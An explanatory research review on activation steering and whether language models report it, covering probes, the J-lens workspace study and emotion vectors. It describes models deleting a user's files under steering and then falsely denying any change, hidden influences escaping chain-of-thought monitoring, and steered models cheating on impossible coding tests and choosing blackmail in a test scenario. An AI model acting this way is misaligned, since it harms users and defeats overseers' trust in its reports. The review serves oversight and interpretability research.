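# Activation Steering That Language Models Do Not Report, and How to Detect It

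## What activation steering is, and what it means for a model not to report it

Activation steering is a way of changing a language model's behaviour while it runs. An experimenter takes a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and adds it to the model's activations, the intermediate values that the model computes between reading a prompt and producing the next word. The prompt stays the same, and so do the model's trained weights. The model's choices can still change a good deal, and the model may have nothing to say about it. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, offered Qwen2.5-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download, two buttons. One did nothing. The other promised the model relief from pain but deleted the user's files. Without steering the model never pressed the harmful button; with a vector derived from descriptions of pain it did so in 38% of trials, and when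 Ferrara asked afterwards whether anything had changed, it never once indicated that anything had. (A sadness vector made it press the button more often still, so the effect is not peculiar to pain.)

People who oversee AI systems or study AI welfare rely heavily on models' self-reports. A gap between what influences a model's behavior and what it reports is therefore a practical problem, but measuring that gap is harder than asking a question and recording the answer.

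### The residual stream and the steering vector

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector, called the residual stream, passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

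Attention is the part of a layer that lets a token draw on the vectors of earlier tokens. A vector added at an early token can therefore affect later ones. If someone adds it at the output of layer 16, later positions can first pick it up in layer 17. Experimenters may therefore steer a model while it works on a task, stop, and then ask about the steering in a new turn, where the model can still attend to the altered positions.

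Steering works because many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. Word vectors gave an early hint, since the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matches the step from "man" to "woman", an analogy that Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, draw explicitly. To find the direction for a concept, the usual recipe is to run the model on two contrasting sets of text and subtract the averages:

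v = mean(h on set A) − mean(h on set B)

Here h is the residual stream at one chosen layer, often at the last token of each text. If set A holds harmful requests and set B harmless ones, whatever the two sets share (grammar, chat formatting, the mere fact of being a request) roughly cancels, and the remainder points from harmless towards harmful. To steer, the experimenter replaces h with

h + αv

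at that layer, where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The later layers then carry on as usual with the altered numbers.

A label such as "pain direction" thus describes the texts used in the subtraction, and seemingly minor choices about those texts affect how well the vector works. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) compared sources for the vector across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Vectors from the last token of a prompt that requests a behaviour had an average success rate of 48%, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over text that already displays the behaviour. They propose that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do, which the model represents most clearly just before it starts.

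The effect of steering also depends on which tokens receive the vector. On Llama-3.1-8B, when Ferrara added vectors only while the model read its task, 59% of the answers were identical to the unsteered ones. When Ferrara kept adding them while the model wrote its answer, that share fell to 17%.

### Dose

The coefficient α means little by itself, because activations differ in length from layer to layer and from model to model. A more useful measure is the dose, which is the length of the added vector αv divided by the typical length of the activations at that layer. For example, if the activations have a typical length of about 50 and αv has a length of 30, the dose is 30/50 = 0.6.

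That is a large change. If the added vector is at right angles to the activation, as a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly is, the result has a length of about 58 and points 31 degrees away from the original direction. Ferrara's pain experiments use doses from 0.3 to 1.5, and 0.6 is close to the setting at which earlier researchers had found changes in behaviour.

Steering that is too weak has little visible effect. Bigelow and colleagues explain this using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that a behaviour occurs and the chance that it does not. In their model, each extra unit of steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve. If a behaviour starts with a probability of 0.3%, adding 3 to its log-odds three times raises the probability to about 6%, then 55%, then 96%. The first increase would be easy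 to miss, but the second would look like a sudden change in behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, the measured curves had this shape within a limited range of steering strengths.

Beyond that range the pattern no longer holds. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered the same model towards 50 different behaviours and found that expression of the target trait typically rose to a peak at a modest strength and then fell, while the text became steadily less coherent. Excessive doses are especially damaging to self-reports. When Ferrara kept a vector on at a dose of 1.5 while the model answered questions about itself, most of the replies were no longer usable answers but prose in the mood the vector was steering towards. The informative doses are therefore those that change the model's behaviour but leave it able to answer questions.

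### Where the method came from and where it is unreliable

Ye and colleagues trace activation steering to Subramani and colleagues in 2022, followed in 2023 by Turner and colleagues, who steered models by adding activations, and Zou and colleagues, who called their approach representation engineering. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues applied the difference-of-means method to Llama 2 and called it contrastive activation addition, which became a common baseline.

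Much of the follow-up work examines the limits of steering. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours on Llama-2-7B-chat and found that steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% for the best behaviours to 50% for the worst. Steering worked well where the pairs of examples all differed in roughly the same direction. Where the directions varied widely, their average represented them poorly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends this work, concludes that a single straight direction is too simple a tool for some behaviours.

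How well steering works also depends on the kind of behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 91 out of 100 in Bas and Novak's tests, compared with 88 for a plain instruction in the prompt. For impersonating public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 51, compared with 89 for the instruction. A vector can apparently strengthen a disposition the model already has, but it is bad at supplying facts. Bigelow and colleagues add that steering usually works in only one layer or a few, and that it had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini.

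*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurements. It tested 67 behaviours on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and could reliably steer 52, 52 and 47 of them, respectively. In between a third and a half of the pairs tested, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other. Some of these side effects differed depending on which behaviour was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

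Both problems make it harder to interpret a model's failure to report a vector. The experimenter first has to show that the vector had an effect. And if a model under a "fear" vector acts differently without mentioning fear, the vector may have changed several things at once, and fear may not have caused the change in behaviour.

### Four senses of "not verbalised"

Researchers describe several quite different findings by saying that a model does not verbalise an influence.

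One sense of not reporting applies to the steering direction itself, before the model produces any text. The logit lens passes a vector through the model's output step, as though it were the final activation, to show which words it makes more likely. A newer, related method, the Jacobian lens, lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. A direction that yields no sensible words under such a readout does not decode into language.

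A second finding is omission, in which the model writes an answer, perhaps with pages of reasoning, without mentioning the influence. In this report, a *mention* is something the model brings up unprompted. The model has not denied the influence, because nobody has asked about it.

A *report* is an answer to a direct question about the model's own state. When the steered Qwen model indicated that nothing had changed, its report was false, which is a stronger result than if it had only failed to mention the steering.

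Finally, a model may notice that something has changed but be unable to say what. *Detection* means saying that there was a change, and *identification* means correctly saying what it was. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, separated the two by injecting 821 concepts into two very large open models. Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injected thought in 54% of coherent trials at its best layer, but it did not name the right concept in more than 14% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 (75%) were "apple", whereas a model with access to the content of the injection should at least make wrong guesses that resemble the injected concept.

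In practice, some of these four findings can hold when others do not, so evidence for one does not settle the rest. On trials where the two models denied any injection, Lederman and Mahowald applied the logit lens to the middle layers and found that "yes" had risen relative to "no", often by a factor of 10 to 1,000 compared with unsteered runs. Similarly, a model that never mentions an influence might report it if asked, and a model that denies an influence might still mention it in its reasoning.

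### What a self-report has to beat

A steered model could output "Yes, I notice an injected thought, and it is about sadness" in several ways that do not require introspection.

It could be a guess, or a habit of saying yes. The remedy is the sham run, a trial with the same questions and no injection. Let H be the share of steered trials in which the model claims a change (its hits) and F the share of sham trials in which it does so (its false alarms). Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, an earlier paper that sets out the controls behind the pain study, scores the gap between the two with a standard measure from psychology:

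d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that says yes in 90% of steered trials looks impressive until it says yes in 90% of sham trials as well, which gives a d′ of zero.

Sham runs reveal whether a model always leans towards yes, but they miss a lean caused by the injection itself, which appears only in the steered trials. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama-3.1-8B. With a strong injection at the first layer, the model seemed to detect injected concepts with 97% accuracy. But when they kept the injection and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, the push towards yes was practically the same size, so the apparent detection had nothing to do with noticing the injection. Unrelated questions with a known answer of no are easy to add to any such experiment.

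A model might also react to generic disruption. Almost any large enough vector disturbs the computation, and a model that detects only the disturbance has not recognised a specific concept such as pain or sadness. Researchers therefore run a random-direction control, in which they inject a vector with no intended meaning. Most studies give this vector the same length as the real one. Ferrara argues that this is too lenient, because a random vector usually disrupts the model less than a real one of the same length. Ferrara instead rescales the random vector until it shifts the model's next-word probabilities as much as the real vector does. In the pain study, the two shifts match to within about 3%.

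A model might also infer that it was steered from its own writing, since the steered answer stays in the conversation, where the model can read it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) shows this kind of inference with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Models told to write a crazy sentence often reported a high temperature when the real one was low, because they were judging by the style of the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, does not count a report as introspection if the model could have inferred its state from its earlier output. Under that standard, and with the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time. Lindsey stresses that even then the model usually failed. Anthropic has since replaced that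 model.

The text-only control measures how much the text alone reveals. Ferrara has the model read the finished transcript, including the answer it wrote under steering, once with the vector reapplied over the task and the answer and once with no vector. Both readings end with the same question. If the model names sadness in 12 trials out of 100 with the vector and in 10 without it, only the difference of two might reflect introspection. Ferrara acknowledges that an untrained copy of the same model is about the least capable reader one could pick, and that a more capable one might find more in the text. This weakness matters little when the model fails to report the steering, but it would matter a lot if the paper claimed that the model could report it.

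A report that meets all of these conditions still doesn't establish what the model noticed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials that pushed the model towards a concept with an odd prompt instead of a change to its activations. Four open-weight models frequently classified these as injections, even with explicit instructions to tell the two apart. They seem to register that something is unusual, but not specifically that someone has altered their internal state. Naming the concept is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a vector for "love" makes the word "love" more likely in any sentence, including one that begins "I am thinking about".

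### Linear probes and chains of thought

A model may fail to report a steering vector because the effect has faded by the time the question arrives, leaving nothing to report. To test for this, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and labels the activation "steered" if the sum passes a threshold. They fit the weights on trials where they know whether the model was steered, then test the probe on tasks not used in training. In the earlier of the two papers, Ferrara compared probes with self-reports. The probes identified steered trials with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. Self-reports across eight models did no better than guessing.

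A probe can show that an outside observer with labelled examples can extract information from a model's activations, but not that the model uses that information. Ye and colleagues encountered the same distinction when they found that activations taken after a behaviour had appeared in the text made weak steering vectors, even though a probe may well be able to detect the behaviour from them.

The other place to look is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The model reads this text as it writes, so the text can influence the answer, but it need not list everything else that did. Developers who monitor chains of thought for signs of trouble assume that the written reasoning matches the actual reasoning fairly closely. Steering can test this assumption directly because the experimenter knows one cause of the answer in advance and can search the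 text for it. However, the vector is often still active while the model writes its reasoning, so it can affect the tone or the choice of arguments there without being mentioned.

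## Splitting a concept into a part the model can report and a part it cannot

Linear probes can find a concept in a model's activations even when the model denies that anything is there. This may be because a model can put only some of its internal information into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) tested this idea by splitting the vector for each of several ordinary concepts into a short weighted list of words and a remainder, which made up about 93% of the vector by the usual measure. The model's reports depended almost entirely on the list of words.

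If the leftover part still changes what a model does, which it might, someone could steer the model with a vector very close to the original and the model would be almost unable to report it. The experiments support part of this idea and count against another part. Most of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer Claude models have since succeeded.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The word list comes from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which refines the older logit lens. Both imitate the model's output step, which rescales the final vector to a standard size (norm), multiplies it by a matrix W_U to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities (softmax). The logit lens applies this step directly to an activation h from a middle layer:

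softmax(W_U norm(h))

The logit lens skips the remaining layers, which is a reasonable approximation late in the model. Earlier on, those layers still change the activations a lot, so the logit lens often produces gibberish. On one question whose answer was "red" and whose unstated middle step was Mars, it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" at depths where the J-lens already listed "color".

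The J-lens takes the remaining layers into account by measuring their average effect. Suppose someone nudges h very slightly at one token position, t. The nudge travels through the later layers and shifts the final-layer vector at that position and at every later position t′. For a tiny nudge, the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix called the Jacobian records the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues computed this matrix for many pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of text, each 128 tokens long, and averaged the results:

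J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Each layer gets one such matrix. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the usual output step:

softmax(W_U norm(J h))

The result is a ranked list of words. If J is the identity matrix, the formula is the same as the logit lens. The method also gives each token a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row in the matrix W_U J. An experimenter can add this vector to the residual stream like any other steering vector.

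Averaging over many passages separates what a model could say from what it is about to say. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer "yes" if a text mentions a fish. In that prompt, activity along a "fish" direction makes the word "yes" more likely. In most other passages it doesn't, but across many passages it slightly raises the chance that the word "fish" appears at some later point. Averaging therefore dilutes the effect on "yes" and keeps the effect on "fish".

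The J-lens also benefits from counting later positions as well as the next one. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), written in response to the paper at Anthropic's invitation. In the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already looks up "basketball" and "Chicago" when it reaches "Jordan", before the text shows which fact it will need. "Basketball" is a reasonable guess for a later word, though a poor one for the next, so counting later positions helps the J-lens find it.

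### The J-space and the remainder

The vocabulary contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a large enough mixture of J-lens vectors can reproduce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, and only in positive amounts. Given a vector x, a fitting procedure looks for the best approximation of the form

x ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c at least zero

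where the v's are J-lens vectors and k is usually no more than 25. The J-space is the set of all points that such short sums can produce. The fitted sum is the J-space part of x, and the difference between x and the sum is the remainder.

The limit of 25 is roughly the number of J-lens vectors that are active above chance at any one time in Sonnet 4.5. Together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. The J-space is also limited to the layers from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth, which the paper calls the workspace. In about the first third of the model the readouts are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they just give the next token.

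Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to be bookkeeping. For example, the researchers found a feature there for the loop variable in a countdown loop and another for the first digit of a page range in a citation. But the boundary depends on k, since a longer list of words would capture more of any vector. The remainder is therefore whatever a short list of words fails to capture, and it takes an experiment to find out whether the model can report it.

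### Which part the reports depend on

For each concept, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They used 16 J-lens vectors to split the result into a J-space part, which held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder.

They then asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and to name it in one word. In one case, the J-lens listed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". To test whether the answer depended on the "Soccer" vector, they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in the activation and left everything else unchanged. The model then said it had been thinking of rugby. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the paper, explains that if the J-space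 only displayed a decision made elsewhere, like a scoreboard, editing it would not have changed the answer.

Across 14 categories, swaps with pure J-lens vectors put the new item among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials. Swaps along the J-space parts of the concept vectors did so in 59%, and swaps along the remainders in 5%. (A place in the top five is a looser standard than actually saying the word.)

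A second test is closer to the steering experiments in which a model has to name an injected concept. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they started the model's reply for it with a claim to have detected a thought, its top guess was "elephant", much as Qwen3-235B's was "apple". "Elephant" also ranked high in the J-lens while the model was reading the question, which suggested that the model drew its answer from the J-space at those earlier positions. So the researchers injected J-lens vectors there, such as the one for "lightning", and in most trials the model named the injected concept.

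The "lightning" vector did not make the model write "lightning" earlier in its reply. This partly answers the objection that a vector for a word just makes that word more likely everywhere. However, the experimenters supplied the claim of detection, so this set-up tests whether the model can identify the concept and provides little evidence about whether it would have noticed anything by itself.

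The split gave a similar result here. At its most effective strength, the J-space part led the model to name the concept nearly as often as a pure J-lens vector did. The remainder rarely led the model to name it, even at several times the strength.

Even the remainder's small effect seems to depend on the J-space. Later layers could infer the concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space. To block this route, Gurnee and colleagues clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates at every position and layer, holding them at their values from an unaltered run. The remainder's effect then fell to zero in the category test and almost to zero in the injection test.

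Part of this result follows from the method. The J-lens vector for "rugby" is defined as the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "rugby". The fitting procedure leaves a remainder at right angles to the J-lens vectors it has used. If "rugby" is one of them, the remainder should do almost nothing to make the model say "rugby", at least for small changes averaged over many contexts. The experiment shows that this still holds for large changes in one particular situation, which the method does not guarantee. But tasks in which the model never says the concept give better evidence that the J-space does more than prepare words for output.

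### How an injected concept reaches the answer

Attention has to carry an injected concept from the question to the position where the model answers, and each layer has many attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues used only the model's weights to calculate how strongly each head passes on J-lens vectors compared with random directions, and how faithfully it copies each vector without confusing it with others. They called the top 1% of heads in the workspace layers broadcast heads.

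Switching off these few broadcast heads cut the model's rate of reporting an injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers did not lower it. On ordinary text, removing the broadcast heads changed the model's first choice of next token at only 5% of positions, versus 2% for the random heads. A model can evidently lose most of its ability to report an injected concept while its ordinary predictions stay nearly the same. A "no" from the model may therefore mean that the concept was active earlier but never reached the answer.

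### What equal rescaling does to the comparison

The split between 6.5% and 93.5% looks more lopsided than it is, because variance goes with the square of length. A part with 6.5% of the variance has √0.065 ≈ 0.25 of the whole vector's length, or about a quarter. The remainder has √0.935 ≈ 0.97 of the length. (The lengths add up to more than one because the two parts are at right angles to each other.)

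Before the report tests, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every change to the same size. Bringing both parts to the length of the whole vector requires multiplying the J-space part by 3.92 and the remainder by 1.03, so the rescaling amplifies the reportable part almost four times as much as the remainder.

The figures of 59% and 5% therefore compare the two parts at equal length, and they show that the J-space part is far more effective for its size. They don't measure how much it contributes inside an intact concept vector, where it is only a quarter as long and would presumably succeed in fewer than 59% of trials. Length is less likely to explain the remainder's low score, because rescaling the remainder to the length of the whole vector barely changes it. The researchers also tried a range of strengths in the injection test and got few reports from the remainder.

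By the same arithmetic, ordinary steering with such a concept vector at a dose of 0.6 adds the J-space part at a dose of only about 0.15 and the remainder at 0.58. Deleting the J-space part would turn the vector by just 15 degrees, leaving a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original (1 means the same direction).

Differences of that size also arise by chance. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied the direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from the characters it can play. When they extracted this direction twice in English from Qwen3-32B, the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.969. Judged by cosine similarity, a concept vector without its reportable part could be mistaken for a routine second estimate of the same vector. But unlike sampling noise, which points in no particular direction,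 the deletion removes exactly the part that the model's reports depend on.

### Can the remainder steer behaviour?

One of the paper's prompts has the model complete a sentence about how many legs a web-spinning animal has. To reach 8, the model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to legs, but the word "spider" never appears in its output. The J-lens does list "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" vector with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. On 50 such two-hop questions, swaps of this kind produced the intended new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

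Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17%, so the model seems to use the animal before it has worked out the number. If the "spider" vector simply contained a bit of "8", both swaps should have worked at the same depth. Nanda successfully replicated the paper's core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He considers the depth comparison good evidence for Claude, but in some of his Qwen prompts the two swaps were about equally effective.

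To split the hidden step itself, the researchers averaged activations over prompts that imply the same thing in different words. They used 25 J-lens vectors this time, and the J-space part typically held 10 to 15% of the variance. They then ran the swaps on 90 questions.

| What the swap changed | Category test: new item in the top five outputs | Two-hop test: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
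| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates clamped | no effect | 6% |

The percentages in the two columns cannot be compared directly, because the columns use different vectors and different standards of success, and the paper describes equal rescaling only for the report tests. In the two-hop column, the remainder changed the answer on about 25 of the 90 questions. Under the clamp, that fell to about 5, so most of the remainder's influence depended on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space. The remainder can therefore redirect the model's reasoning, but mostly by turning into the kind of activation that the model can report.

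### Tasks that do not depend on the J-space

Other tasks are unaffected by changes to the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages, none of which named its own language, and swapped that language for another in the J-space while the model read the question. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, but only some of them depended on it.

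Part of this has a simpler explanation. The swap covered only the words of the question, so a model continuing the text could pick up the language directly from the Spanish words in the passage.

A second experiment avoids that problem by applying its swap at every position. The model continued text with a fixed line width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. It broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked for the line length directly, numbers appeared in the J-lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed "F" to "S".

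In the line-breaking condition, the swap had little to exchange because the J-space held no count. It is more telling that the model used the count at all. The model may also represent numbers in a form that the J-lens vectors for number words do not match, a possibility the researchers raise when other number swaps fail.

Probes give more direct evidence. The researchers built a probe for verb tense, removed its J-space part, and gave the model a sentence in the past tense. The probe's reading rose by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. Models choose correct verb forms in such passages, so they use the tense information without its name entering the J-space.

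The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 still did about as well on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text, but its performance on two-hop reasoning fell almost to zero. The removal hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

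Some behaviour therefore uses information outside the J-space, but this does not show that injecting the remainder of a concept vector would produce strong steering that the model cannot report. In the language and line-width experiments, the information came from the text the model was reading, and the researchers altered only the J-space. A direct test would instead inject only the remainder during one of these automatic tasks, clamp the J-space, check that the behaviour changes, and then question the model, with sham runs for comparison.

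Gurnee and colleagues do not report such a test. Their closest result is the 6% under the clamp, and two-hop reasoning is an unfavourable task for this test because it depends heavily on the J-space.

Yoo and colleagues show why the direct test matters. They steered Qwen3-32B with the whole assistant direction while using a role-play prompt designed to make it help with harmful requests. Across nine languages, the share of replies that gave clear help fell from 51% to 23% when they steered towards the assistant and rose to 58% when they steered away from it. They also used the J-lens to list the words that best fit the direction. In 26 of 31 languages, the top word was "recommendations" or "policies", which gives little hint of the effect on harmful requests. Because they added the whole direction, the change in behaviour could have come from either part.

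### Reportable content that the model does not mention

A concept can also be in the J-space without the model mentioning it. In the experiment with the broadcast heads intact, the model reported injected concepts in only about half of the trials. Anthropic therefore somewhat overstates the link in its summary when it writes that Claude, if asked what it is thinking about, will say what is in its J-space.

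A model can also have content in its J-space without mentioning it unprompted. Gurnee and colleagues found which of two options Sonnet 4.5 preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then started its answer for it with the option it liked less. The word "BUT" rose sharply in the J-lens. In 88% of cases the model still argued for the option it liked less, and it never switched back to defend the one it preferred. J-space content can also affect decisions. Removing vectors for words such as "fictional" changed how the model behaved in a test scenario.

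Naming a concept and acting on it may depend on different layers. In one test, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower implied France, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But when asked for a different country, it named France about five times as often as before. A correct report therefore doesn't guarantee that the model can still use the concept in other ways.

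### Criticism of the workspace account

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised brain processes work in parallel, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar function in Claude, but take no position on whether the model has experiences.

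In their commentary, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark. Their main reservation about the first draft was that it did not show ignition, the abrupt all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. Activations in early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the model's depth they settled close to one country or the other.

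Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 active concepts were a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory. But when the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at once, and only one or two in any single layer. A difference in architecture remains, since a transformer has nothing quite like the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain.

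In the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study AI consciousness and welfare, agree that some of the model's representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, but they are not convinced that these belong to one unified system. Perhaps each kind of content becomes available through its own mechanism. The J-lens picks out directions that influence later words, so J-lens vectors may have unusually strong connections partly because of how the researchers selected them. The scores for broadcast heads are averages, so each head could carry only fragments of the J-space. This matters for steering because, if these doubts are right, results for sports and countries may not carry over to a vector for pain or risk-taking.

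Nanda accepts that models have some kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives access to it, but he is less sure of the details and expects both misses and false positives. He also warns that errors in the J-lens vectors probably matter more for interventions than for reading, because removing an imperfect vector removes only a fraction of the concept. The clamp has the same weakness, so some of the 6% that remained under it could be J-space content that it failed to hold fixed.

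### What the J-lens misses

The researchers regard the J-lens as an approximation. Each J-lens vector belongs to a single token, and many concepts have no token of their own. "Blackmail" shows up only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". So they also built the template lens, which averages the model's activations just before about 12,700 common words would appear, including words that span several tokens. Using it to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake* changed the model's answer from Russian to German. The J-lens vectors for "tch" and "beeth" could not do this. A split based only on single tokens would therefore have put some usable, and perhaps reportable, information about Tchaikovsky into the remainder.

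A list of words also leaves out how the words fit together, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. At some positions the top words make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether that is noise, a concept without a single-token name, or something meaningful they do not recognise. They also do not know whether the first third of the model contains nothing the model could report or the J-lens cannot read those layers.

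The most important gap for steering is that the researchers have no way to predict whether a given task will use the J-space. They chose examples where the difference between flexible and automatic tasks seemed clear, but for many tasks of practical interest it isn't. They add that a misaligned behaviour could become automatic with enough training and then run without appearing in the J-space.

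## Steering with emotion directions: cheating that shows no emotion in the text

A steering vector can correspond to an ordinary word and still leave no trace in what the model writes. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) added a vector for "desperate" to Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it worked on programming tasks that had no honest solution. The model cheated much more often, and in one transcript its reasoning read like a programmer calmly working through a problem. Under the logit lens, the vector favours words such as "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", but the model didn't use them to describe the influence.

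### Building and checking the emotion vectors

The Anthropic researchers began with 171 emotion words. For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. This produced about 205,000 stories. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about desperation had to convey it through what the character did, thought and felt.

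The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. Each emotion's vector is the average for that emotion's stories minus the average across all emotions. To remove irrelevant variation, they also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the main directions in which these varied, and removed those directions from every emotion vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

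On a large collection of unrelated documents, the vectors responded most strongly to passages about the matching emotion. A more demanding test changed only the dose in a prompt where a user reported taking Tylenol. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active. Since the wording barely changed, the vectors must reflect something about what the dose means.

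The vectors also affected the model's choices. The researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time, from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score based on the results, as in chess ratings. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. The researchers looked for a lasting representation of one character's emotional state and found no convincing one. If there isn't one, a model asked later about its state would have to recover the answer from earlier positions through attention.

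### Cheating on impossible coding tasks

Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven coding tasks whose tests no legitimate program could pass. The model could point this out or cheat, for example by writing the expected outputs into its code.

They varied the steering strength, which the paper gives as a dose, from −0.1 to +0.1. These doses are small. If the steering vector is at right angles to an activation, a dose of 0.05 turns the activation by about 3 degrees, compared with 31 degrees for the dose of 0.6 in Ferrara's pain experiments.

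| Steering | Cheating, all seven tasks (strength 0.1) | Cheating, list-summing task (strength 0.05) | Blackmail scenario (strength 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | shown only on a graph | 30% | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | about 70% | 100% | 72% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | about 5% | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" subtracted | about 65% | 100% | 66% |
| "Calm" added | about 10% | 0% | 0% |

The paper gives the overall cheating rate for the seven tasks only at the two ends of the steering range and plots the rest as a curve. It describes the rise from 5% to 70% as fourteen-fold, but both figures come from steered models. The list-summing task gives a fairer comparison with normal behaviour. Its rate rises from 30% without steering to 100% with it, though this task evidently responds to steering more strongly than the average of the seven.

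Generic disruption is unlikely to explain the change in cheating, because adding and subtracting the same vector disturb the activations by the same amount but had opposite effects. The "desperate" vector also becomes active without steering. In one transcript, its activation rose as the model's attempts kept failing, stayed high while the model considered a shortcut, and dropped once the shortcut passed the tests.

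### Two transcripts with the same shortcut

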